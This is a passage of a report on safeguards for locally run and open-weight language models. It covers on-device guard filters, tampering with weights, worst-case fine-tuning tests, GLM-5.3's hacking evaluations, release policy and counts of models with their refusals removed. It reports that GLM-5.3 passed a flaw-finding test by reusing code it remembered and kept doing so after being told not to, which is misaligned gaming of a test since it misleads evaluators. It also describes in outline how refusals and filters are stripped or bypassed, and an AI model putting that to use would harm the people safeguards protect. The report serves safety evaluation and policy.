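Guards also take time. Shekar and colleagues found that a model with 0.8 billion weights read 60 to 74 tokens per second on the same phone. A guard of that size would need five to seven seconds to read a 100-token request and a 300-token answer. The program can check the answer while the main model is still writing it, but then the user may read the start of a harmful answer before the guard stops it.

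A program can avoid most of this overhead by reading the main model's internal activity, as HARISSA's probes do, instead of running a second model. *PGuard* (2026) takes this approach and scored the text every ten tokens in its main tests. But such a guard depends on one particular model, so an owner who retrains or replaces that model has to check that the guard still works.

Whoever administers the machine can switch off either kind of guard, but that person isn't always the user. A parent can keep the administrator password to a child's laptop, and a hospital's doctors can't change the filter on a server that the IT department runs.

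### LiteLMGuard, a filter for phones

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter with only 15 million weights, which take up about 30 MB at 16 bits each. The filter reads the request, not the answer, and decides whether the main model should respond. It was right 97.75% of the time on the researchers' own test questions, with error rates of 1.6% and 2.9% for the two kinds of request.

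In a chat app on a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, the filter added 100 to 160 milliseconds, with an average of about 135, which few users would notice. It was also used to protect seven small models, three of which had answered more than 80% of harmful requests without a jailbreak. Across direct requests and two kinds of jailbreak, the filter removed at least 87% of the unsafe answers on average.

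The filter classified 94% of the requests correctly, second only to ShieldGemma, a guard more than a hundred times larger. But both test sets contained only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The evidence on false alarms comes from the researchers' own dataset, and the filter may do worse on the requests people actually make on their phones. The filter caught every request in one of the two jailbreaks, but that jailbreak wraps each request in a similar story, and the filter may have recognized the story rather than the harmful request.

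LiteLMGuard is most useful to people who don't know their model has been modified. Nakka and colleagues designed it for people who download a model that an attacker has prepared to misbehave after quantization. The filter is separate from the model, so it still works when the model's own refusals are gone.

### SAFESHIELD, a series of checks

SAFESHIELD, the system by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, puts more software around a small model. In their tests the model was a Qwen3 with four billion weights. A request passes through four stages:

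1. The program compares the request with a list of harmless patterns and admits any match at once. It rejects other requests if they match a list of forbidden patterns or if a small guard model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, detects an attempt to manipulate the assistant.
2. It works out what the user wants by comparing the request with stored examples. Signs of self-harm, for instance, can trigger special instructions to the main model.
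3. It searches a library of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt.
4. After the model has answered, the program screens the answer for harmful content, has the model answer several more times to see whether the answers agree, and compares the answer with the passages it found. It then releases the answer or replaces it with a safe alternative.

Zhou and colleagues tested a model with and without SAFESHIELD on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The model alone refused 69.0% of the harmful requests and answered 98.5% of the harmless ones. Adding SAFESHIELD raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 88.0% but lowered the answer rate for harmless ones to 89.5%.

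Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful and the same rates applied, SAFESHIELD would stop 19 more harmful requests than the model alone but would also block about 890 more harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its blocks would be false alarms. An honest owner who keeps getting false alarms will probably loosen the filter or turn it off.

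The results also vary a lot between tests. On a standard set of 400 harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 15.75% to 0.25%. The first stage accounted for nearly all of this drop, since removing the last stage made no difference. On a harder set that Zhou and colleagues assembled themselves, the system handled only 81% of harmful and manipulative requests correctly.

The delay depends on how many stages a request passes through. It averaged 297 milliseconds on the 400 harmful requests, because the program rejected most of them before the model wrote anything. A harmless question about the capital of France took 917 milliseconds. Removing the first stage sent more requests through the later ones and raised the average to four seconds. The researchers don't name the hardware, so these times are a poor guide to how fast the system would run on a laptop.

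Filters often have a setting that records problems without blocking anything. Zhou and colleagues tested an equivalent by having the program log each first-stage rejection and continue. The share of harmful requests the program stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, even though the filter detected just as many. The log is still useful to a hospital that wants to review how staff use its assistant, but it contains their requests, so it needs the same protection as patient notes.

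### What Apple and Google build in

In June 2026 Apple introduced two on-device language models, developed in collaboration with Google. One has three billion weights, and the other has 20 billion, kept in the phone's storage, but uses only one to four billion at a time. Apple trains the models for safety in many languages, runs separate guard models for particular languages, and has people try to make the models misbehave, with native speakers helping.

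Other companies' apps can use the built-in model through a software toolkit called the Foundation Models framework. According to Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), filters check the model's input and output. The input includes the app's own instructions and any calls to other tools. If a filter blocks something, the app receives an error, and its developer has to decide what to show the user.

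Apple tells developers that they remain responsible for everything else. Apple trained the model to follow an app's instructions over the user's text, so it advises developers to put safety rules in the instructions and never include untrusted text there. It also asks them to consider what people will do with the answers. For example, an app that invents recipes should warn about allergens. A contract clause in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires developers to follow Apple's rules on acceptable use and "maintain reasonable guardrails" that support those rules.

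The phone's user cannot turn these filters off, but an app's developer can choose a looser setting meant for apps that rework existing text. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee warns that turning the filters off is appropriate only in some cases and that the model may still refuse. Developers can also avoid Apple's model. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* announces that the framework now accepts other companies' models, including hosted ones such as Claude and Gemini. Users of such an app depend on whatever safeguards that model and the app's developer provide.

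False alarms are a common complaint here too. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reports that a test version of iOS 27 blocked a snooker player's name. Apple's staff ask developers to send in such prompts.

Google's SafetyCore, an Android service introduced in November 2024, is a more specialized filter that detects nudity and other sensitive content in images. When it flags a picture in Google Messages, the app blurs it and shows a warning, and the picture never leaves the phone. The filter protects the recipient, who therefore has good reason to leave it on.

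Google relies partly on rules for its downloadable health models. Its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* forbids attempts to get around safety filters. A hospital's lawyers will take the policy seriously, but it won't stop an owner who wants to do harm and works in private.

### Keeping the model and its filters intact

Filters and refusals no longer protect people once someone has altered or defeated them. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) changed 0.19% of the weights in an older Llama chat model. The model then failed to refuse about half of a set of harmful requests but kept nearly all its general ability. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) showed that someone could extract SafetyCore's model from a phone and use it to defeat the filter.

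Device makers have three main ways to protect these files:

| Protection | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files | Unnoticed changes to a file in storage or during download | Harmful behavior the publisher's own file already contains | The maker on a locked device, otherwise the owner |
| Encrypted weights | Copying by someone who has only the file | Copying by someone who controls the device while it runs the model | The maker or app developer |
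| Protected hardware | Interference by malicious software elsewhere on the device | Use of the same weights on another machine | Usually the device maker |

To sign a file, the publisher computes the file's digital fingerprint, a short number that changes completely if even one weight changes. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, although anyone can compute the fingerprint.

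*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) studied the small single-purpose models that come with Apple's operating system, such as its text-message filters. The device checks the signature on the system's files when it starts and doesn't let programs change them while it runs, so an altered model ordinarily would not survive a restart. But the device doesn't check each file again when a program uses it, and someone who jailbreaks the phone can get around the protection.

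A signature on a flawed model remains valid after the publisher releases a better one, so the device also has to refuse older versions. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall the flawed one. Quantizing or fine-tuning a self-hosted model changes its fingerprint, so the original signature no longer applies. The owner can test the modified copy, record its new fingerprint and check the model against that fingerprint from then on.

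Encryption gives a model's weights only limited protection. Guyomard and colleagues explain that the program has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the device can capture them at that point. Apple doesn't always encrypt the weights. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 model files they collected. Encrypting an open-weight model has little purpose because anyone can download the weights.

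Protected hardware is a part of the chip that the rest of the device, including its operating system, cannot read or change. A maker can keep secret keys there, or run a small guard model there so that malicious software can't switch it off. A large language model is harder to fit, since the protected area usually has limited memory. The hardware can also sign a statement of what software the device has loaded, which engineers call attestation. A hospital could use this to keep patient records off laptops that aren't running its approved model. But an owner who wants to do harm can run the model on a computer without such hardware.

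### Checks before a model reaches the phone

Nexus, the program that Shekar and colleagues built to deliver models to phones and computers, carries out some checks before the download. Its server looks at each available model in a fixed order:

1. Does it come from a trusted source, with a license that allows this use?
2. Can the device's software run it?
3. Will it fit in memory with some room to spare?
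4. Is there enough free storage?

Only models that pass all four go to a group of AI agents, which rank them. The agents can't recommend a model that failed, because ordinary code matches their final choice against the list of approved models. The program on the device then checks the file's fingerprint and the free memory.

On simulated devices, all 17 model-device combinations that Nexus labeled as fitting loaded, and 14 of the 15 it labeled as too large failed. "Safe" in these tests means that a model will not overload the device. Shekar and colleagues did not test whether the models give harmful answers, so a model with its refusals removed could pass every check if it came from a source on the trusted list.

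A developer could also use Nexus to test whether the exact model file on a phone still refuses harmful requests. The server can send the phone a set of test prompts, which the phone runs on its own copy of the model before reporting the answers. Shekar and colleagues used this to measure ability and speed. The phone and a server running the same file were both right or both wrong on 171 of 180 questions. The other nine results probably differed because the two processors do the same arithmetic in a slightly different order, which can change an answer when the model's options are nearly tied. The same could happen with refusals, so a test on a server can't fully replace one on the phone.

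### What happens when someone finds a flaw

If a researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes a managed on-device model encourage self-harm, they can report it to the maker, which can retrain the model or update the filter to catch the phrase. Apple tells developers that it will keep updating its model and safety system to fix such problems, and it takes reports through its feedback tool. Its usage terms also let it disable any Apple Intelligence feature without notice, so it can turn a feature off while it prepares a fix.

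How fast a repair arrives depends on where the model is stored. Agyemang and colleagues describe three routes for Apple's smaller models. Some are part of the operating system and change only when the whole system is updated. Apple can deliver others separately, either as variants for comparison or as downloads when a device needs them. A maker that expects to need urgent repairs should deliver the language model separately from full system updates, which many people postpone. Some phones can't install current systems, and iOS 12.5.8 still contains models that predate Apple's current tools.

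Updates can also break features that worked. *Model-level refusal regression on iOS 27 beta for health app prompts* describes an app that summarizes people's glucose readings and menstrual cycles. The app had worked since early 2026, but under a test version of iOS 27 the model refused every request, even though the separate filter let them through. *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* reports more blocked requests around the release of iOS 26.5. These are single reports from developers who can't see what Apple changed. Still, they suggest that a maker should test each repair on harmless requests too, because a bad update reaches everyone.

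The developer of a self-hosted model can publish corrected weights but can't change the copies people already have. Removing the old version from a hosting site doesn't change those copies either. Each owner has to hear about the problem and download the new file. An owner who had fine-tuned or compressed the old model has to repeat that work on the new one and retest the result. The shop with the assistant on its website may never hear about the flaw, and people who have modified copies under other names won't know that the warning applies to them.

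Filters are easier to update than models. Updating LiteLMGuard would mean downloading a few tens of megabytes, and SAFESHIELD's rules are settings that the installer can change without retraining anything. A chat program that updates itself could therefore block the dangerous phrase within days on every machine with updates left on, even though the flawed model stays in place. This would help the shop and the teenager in distress, but the update would not reach an owner who runs the model in another program.

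An organization can manage updates better than an individual can. If a hospital, for example, records which model runs on each machine, its IT department can replace a flawed model on every machine that uses it, much as a provider would.

### Reporting without reading conversations

A maker can fix only the flaws it knows about. The monitoring that providers use to find flaws is missing on private devices and on some servers. For example, Apple sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, where it promises never to store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple, so it has no past conversations to search for signs of misuse.

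Statistical methods could restore part of that knowledge without revealing what any one person did. One of them, randomized response, comes from surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose each phone's filter notes whether it blocked a hidden instruction this week. When the phone reports to the maker, it tells the truth with a probability of 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with a probability of 1/4. If *p* is the true share of phones that blocked something and *r* is the share that report "yes", then

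*r* = ¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*), so *p* = 2*r* − ½

If 26% of a million phones report "yes", the estimated share that blocked something is about 2%, and this estimate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. A phone that reports "yes" has only about a 6% chance of having blocked anything, so its report reveals little about its owner.

The maker could use such counts to notice that attacks are becoming more common or that a new filter blocks far more than the old one, but not to detect rare events. An attack that reached 500 of the million phones would change the true share by 0.05 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the random error. Cryptographic methods that reveal only a total avoid this error and could count rarer events, but someone has to decide in advance what to count. Neither approach would let a provider recognize one fraudster's forty phishing emails,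 close an account or alert a parent.

Nakka and colleagues object that sending people's data to a server for a safety check defeats the purpose of running a model locally. They are right about the content of conversations. The hospital that chose a local model to keep patient notes private gains nothing if a filter company receives them. The objection is much weaker against a guard that runs on the device, or against test prompts and random-noise counts, which contain none of the owner's text.

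The owner of a locked phone can't easily tell what its filter looks for or what it reports. An update that repairs the filter could also widen what it looks for, for example from scam messages to political ones. Makers can reduce this risk by letting outsiders inspect the filter and its reports, and by letting owners turn reporting off. But owners who want to do harm will be the first to turn it off, so counts based on the reports would mostly describe owners who mean no harm.

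## Testing a model before an irreversible release

A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and will hear almost nothing about what hostile owners do with it. The developer therefore has to find out before release what the model could help such owners do.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that determined attackers will alter a model before using it, so testing only how often the finished model refuses dangerous requests, as many developers do, measures the wrong version. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while human experts score roughly 20%. After the researchers retrained the model, it beat the experts.

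All 21 models in TamperBench became harmful under at least one attack, so a developer should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals and should test the model without them. Tests of the released version are still useful because they show how the model will treat people whose copies nobody has deliberately altered, such as a shop's customers or a teenager in distress.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

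Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI call this method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and over a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is far more capable than someone who spends tens of dollars on removing a model's refusals.

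OpenAI's researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests.

To make the model better at biology, the researchers trained it to use a web browser and gave it several collections of biology questions. Early trials had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they also built a set of exercises for that skill.

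For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

They then compared the retrained model with three open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

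| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
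| Average of four outside tests | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on the outside tests. After the extra training, gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

The hacking results were less worrying. Retraining raised the score on professional challenges slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early.

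Wallace and colleagues also estimated that an attacker would need about 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a program for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder in a live network would probably attract attention long before reaching that number.

Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. They concluded that the release would add at most a little to the biological ability available from open models.

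The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates the danger gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not also retrain those models to be as dangerous as possible. But the study could make gpt-oss look too safe in other ways, because the training collections were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release. And o3 is a reasonable yardstick for ability, but not for what attackers could already use freely, because OpenAI ran it behind monitoring and account bans.

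Other researchers have tested models on the same principle at lower cost. The Safety Gap Toolkit, from the summer of 2025, removes the refusals from open models and compares their dangerous abilities before and after. Across Llama and Qwen models, the difference was greater in larger models. O'Brien and colleagues similarly tested their filtered models by trying to teach them the biology that filtering had left out. Casper and colleagues consider tests of tampered models necessary for judging real-world risk, though they list them among the field's open technical problems. Most outside testers could not afford to repeat OpenAI's study in full, and they get the weights only after the release unless the developer gives them early access.

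### What testers found in GLM-5.3

The hacking results for gpt-oss are badly out of date as a guide to open models. On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai had trained the model for this by letting it practice in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

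According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion weights, and Z.ai released them under a license that allows almost any use. At four bits each, the weights would take up about 160 GB, which is too much for nearly any laptop but manageable for a private server.

Z.ai described three protections: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of what the model does, and training to reject malicious tasks (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Of these, only the training affects the model's weights.

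CAISI published its assessment on September 17. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that the model trailed leading American models by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic's results followed on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in the spring and given only to selected organizations. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. Chance could easily produce a gap of six exploits, so the two models are about equal on this test.

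Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and earns its money from hosted models, so it benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones. Anthropic's finding about ability is consistent with what CAISI and others found. The safeguards are harder to compare fairly, because Anthropic controls the servers that Claude runs on and can add filters there.

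Irregular, a security research company, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks that each required many dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios differed. Irregular tested the official release without modifying it, so an attacker who trained the model further might do better.

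A separate experiment by Irregular suggests that some tests overstate what GLM-5.3 can do. The researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model had used code remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. Remembering the original program helps a model spot a planted change, but not a real flaw that has been there all along. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce remembered code, the model often did so anyway, which is a bad sign for anyone who plans to let it work unsupervised.

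Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 trails closed models by four months, while Barry's calculation for Epoch AI puts the gap at six or seven. The two estimates rely on different sets of tests, and neither is precise. But all the outside testers who compared GLM-5.3 with other open models ranked it first, and none of the results suggests that its refusals would stop a determined owner.

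### Marginal risk

Someone deciding whether to release a model like this needs to know what the release would change. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term causes most of the disagreement, because people can fill it in with different comparisons. The same test results for GLM-5.3 support different decisions:

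| Compared with | Evidence | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| The best closed models | About as many exploits as Mythos Preview | Release, since the ability already exists |
| The best earlier open model | More than twice GLM-5.2's ability to develop attacks | Delay |
| Hosted models with filters and bans | Safeguards that usually fail, and no monitoring | Delay |
| Open models expected within months | Open models trail closed ones by only a few months | Release, perhaps after a short delay |
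| Skilled hackers without AI | They can already break into most organizations | Release |

The comparison with Mythos Preview is the weakest argument for release, because Anthropic gave that model only to organizations it had chosen and criminals could not use it. The release should be judged against what an attacker could get the day before. By that standard, GLM-5.3 added a lot, since most attackers had only GLM-5.2 or a hosted model whose provider might catch them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

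The comparison with skilled hackers is also limited, because a model may greatly help someone who couldn't have broken into a hospital's network alone, even though it adds little for a team that already can.

The argument that a similar model will soon appear anyway is stronger. If an equally capable open model would come out in four months, releasing now allows four extra months of misuse but also gives defenders four extra months to use the model. To take invented figures, if misuse would cost $50 million a month and defenders' fixes would save $30 million a month, releasing now does $80 million of net harm. If the fixes would save $70 million a month, it does $80 million of net good. The effect grows with the wait for the next model, and the balance between attackers and defenders determines whether it is good or bad.

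If the wait were one month, the effect would be only a quarter as large, so a developer that expects rivals to release soon has little reason to wait. But every developer can reason this way. Three companies might each publish a model because they expect the other two to, even though none would have published first.

Marginal risk can also stay small at every step while the total danger grows. For example, the best open model might score 40 on a danger test where experts consider 60 unacceptable. If developers may release any model that scores up to five points above the current best, the fourth release can reach 60 without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer could do so by setting a score above which it won't release the weights, whatever is already available.

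It helps to write down the comparison and the limit before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company that wants to argue its model is harmless enough to release, or a competitor that wants to argue the release is reckless, can usually find a comparison that supports its case.

### Options between full release and none

If test results are worrying, a developer can release the model in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend experiments with partial access, which let the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before a full release.

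Developers can give trusted partners access to a model first. Z.ai let selected security organizations use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before it released the weights. If these organizations find and fix software flaws before the release, attackers who get the model later will have fewer to exploit. Anthropic did this on a larger scale with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

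A two-week delay before releasing a model's weights leaves little time to fix the flaws it has found. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Someone has to confirm each flaw, then write and test a correction, and everyone who uses the software has to install the update. A hospital with old equipment may take months to do so, or never do it. Still, an AI governance researcher in Beijing said this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

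A developer can also offer the model as a hosted service before releasing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. In between, the British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). While the model is only hosted, the developer also sees what ordinary users ask for and which refusals fail, and can still correct the model for everyone.

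A hosted period is less informative about hostile owners. Someone who plans to retrain the model has no reason to reveal that plan on a monitored service when the weights will be available in eleven days, so the developer still has to do its own worst-case test. Announcing the release date in advance also makes the release harder to stop. If the institutes had found something alarming on July 25, Moonshot would have had two days to decide whether to stop the release and disappoint a large number of waiting users.

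A third possibility is to release a smaller model and keep the most capable one on the developer's servers. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025 when it released gpt-oss, which was weaker than its hosted o3. Most people with a laptop lose little because they couldn't run the largest model anyway, but a hospital whose private server could run it loses more.

Releasing a smaller model delays the problem, but it is hard to say for how long. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continues, and they write that safe releases will then need new methods. A developer can't assume that a model size that is harmless this year will still be harmless next year, so it has to repeat the worst-case test for each release.

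### The arguments for and against open release

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that defenders can gain more than attackers from capable models, because they far outnumber attackers and have many more chips. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organization, so they have less to gain, and defenders have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

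Saxe also doubts that restriction can work, because stopping the spread of these abilities would take close cooperation between the United States and China, which they have not managed on other urgent matters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* supports this point, since its estimate of the lag covers both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which come from different Chinese companies. If one company had held back its model, the other's would still have been available. A column in Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a highly capable hacking model on their desk, and put their effort into securing computer systems.

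Saxe argues that if American companies stop releasing good open models, businesses and governments elsewhere will depend on Chinese ones, running them on their servers with permission to execute commands. Saxe considers this a greater danger than the help attackers would get from better American models. A capable open model may also be the only one a hospital can use to check its own software if it has to keep its data in-house.

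Parts of this case support hosted models better than open ones. Saxe wants the best abilities to be widely available through closed, monitored models, so that defenders can use them and providers can block attackers. That would give most defenders what they need without publishing any weights. Saxe also accepts that open models let attackers do more without being seen. In another post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes how criminals with a private model could direct groups of hacking agents with little effort and no provider watching.

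The best argument against release is that it is permanent. A developer that publishes the weights can do nothing about existing copies if fears of harm turn out to be justified, whereas it can still publish later if it waits and the fears turn out to be exaggerated. Waiting is therefore worth something even when harm is unlikely, as long as the developer uses the time to learn more.

Attackers can also move faster than defenders in the weeks after a release, because they need only one flaw and can start the same day, while defenders have to find many flaws and then wait for users to install the fixes. A hosted release lets defenders start first, but an open release gives everyone the model at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 within days by warning about open-weight models that approach the best hacking ability. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic,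 but the argument about timing doesn't depend on trusting either company.

The defenders' advantage is also much weaker in biology. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the fix within days, but nobody can do that for the human immune system, and vaccines take months at best. A developer might therefore reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but refuse to publish one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

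Much of the dispute over hacking risk is about measurable facts, such as how many flaws defenders fix during a head start and how soon rivals catch up. Saxe wrote in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, that AI had mostly made existing attacks more efficient and had not caused a crisis. Evidence of actual misuse would show whether that release has changed this. For models near the frontier, delaying release long enough for defenders to fix the flaws they find seems easier to justify than releasing immediately or banning release permanently.

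### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. Developers of free and open-source models generally do not have to give technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on their models, but they must still follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

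The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any risks found, and report serious incidents. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also agree that their tests will draw out as much from the model as realistic attackers could. For models with downloadable weights, those tests should include retraining the model.

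A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only part of their weights at a time. One that uses 40 billion and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴

operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can still place such a model in the group because of its abilities, but it has to notice the model first, and by then people may have downloaded it thousands of times.

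The Act doesn't make developers wait for official approval before they publish weights. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but copies that people have already downloaded would remain.

American rules are lighter. The federal government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation, and no federal law requires a model to pass a safety test before its developer releases the weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, including as a download, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside testers were involved. The law doesn't set a level of danger above which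 they may not release a model.

California's definition of catastrophic risk contains its own version of marginal risk. It excludes information from a model if people can already find it in similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. Under that rule, a developer could cite a textbook, but not a rival's downloadable model, as evidence that the information was already available.

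## What is known about misuse of local models

Tests before a release show what people could do with a model, but not what they go on to do with it. Evidence of actual misuse is scarce for local models because usually only the owner has a record of the conversations. People who write about misuse also tend to treat very different findings as if they proved the same thing, so it helps to grade the evidence:

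| Grade | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | A modified model that anyone can download | Whether anyone uses it to do harm |
| Interest | A forum post asking for a model that never refuses | Whether the person found one and made it work |
| Reported use | Someone's claim to have planned a crime with such a model | Whether the claim is true, where the model ran and whether it helped |
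| Confirmed harm | A victim, and an offender's laptop that holds the model and the matching conversations | How common such cases are |

There is plenty of good evidence of supply, along with a fair amount of interest and some reported use, but confirmed cases of harm from a model run on the offender's own machine are much harder to find.

### Counting modified models

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories that probably contained models modified to weaken their refusals. Most of these repositories held a single model. Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe prompts, such as requests for election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways around regulations. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average, and modified models with 80.0%.

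Model size made little difference to how often modified models complied. Some with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as models with 70 billion. At four bits per weight, a 14-billion-weight model takes up about 7 GB, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for home computers. But a model that complies with every request may still give poor help, as the smallest models in TamperBench did.

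CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026) describes a similar test on terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The two models whose refusals had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Ordinary models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose, but 42% of the time when the user made the same requests while claiming to be a researcher. Someone willing to lie therefore gains less from a modified model than the 100% figure suggests.

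One common method of suppressing a model's refusals is to edit its weights directly. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified this way in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. The edit used to take an expert, but free software can now do it in as little as a few minutes after two lines of instructions.

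Other counts are in the same range. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports over 6,500 in July 2026 in a Transformer article, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Casper put the number at 7,000 in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report the highest count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They trained a program to infer from a model's ancestry and training data whether it had any safeguards.

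| Source | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including ordinary ones that never had any |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories that match a list of keywords, one of which is "roleplay" |
| Casper | 7,000 | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three labels |
| Michigan Public | Over 6,000 | Models modified by one method |

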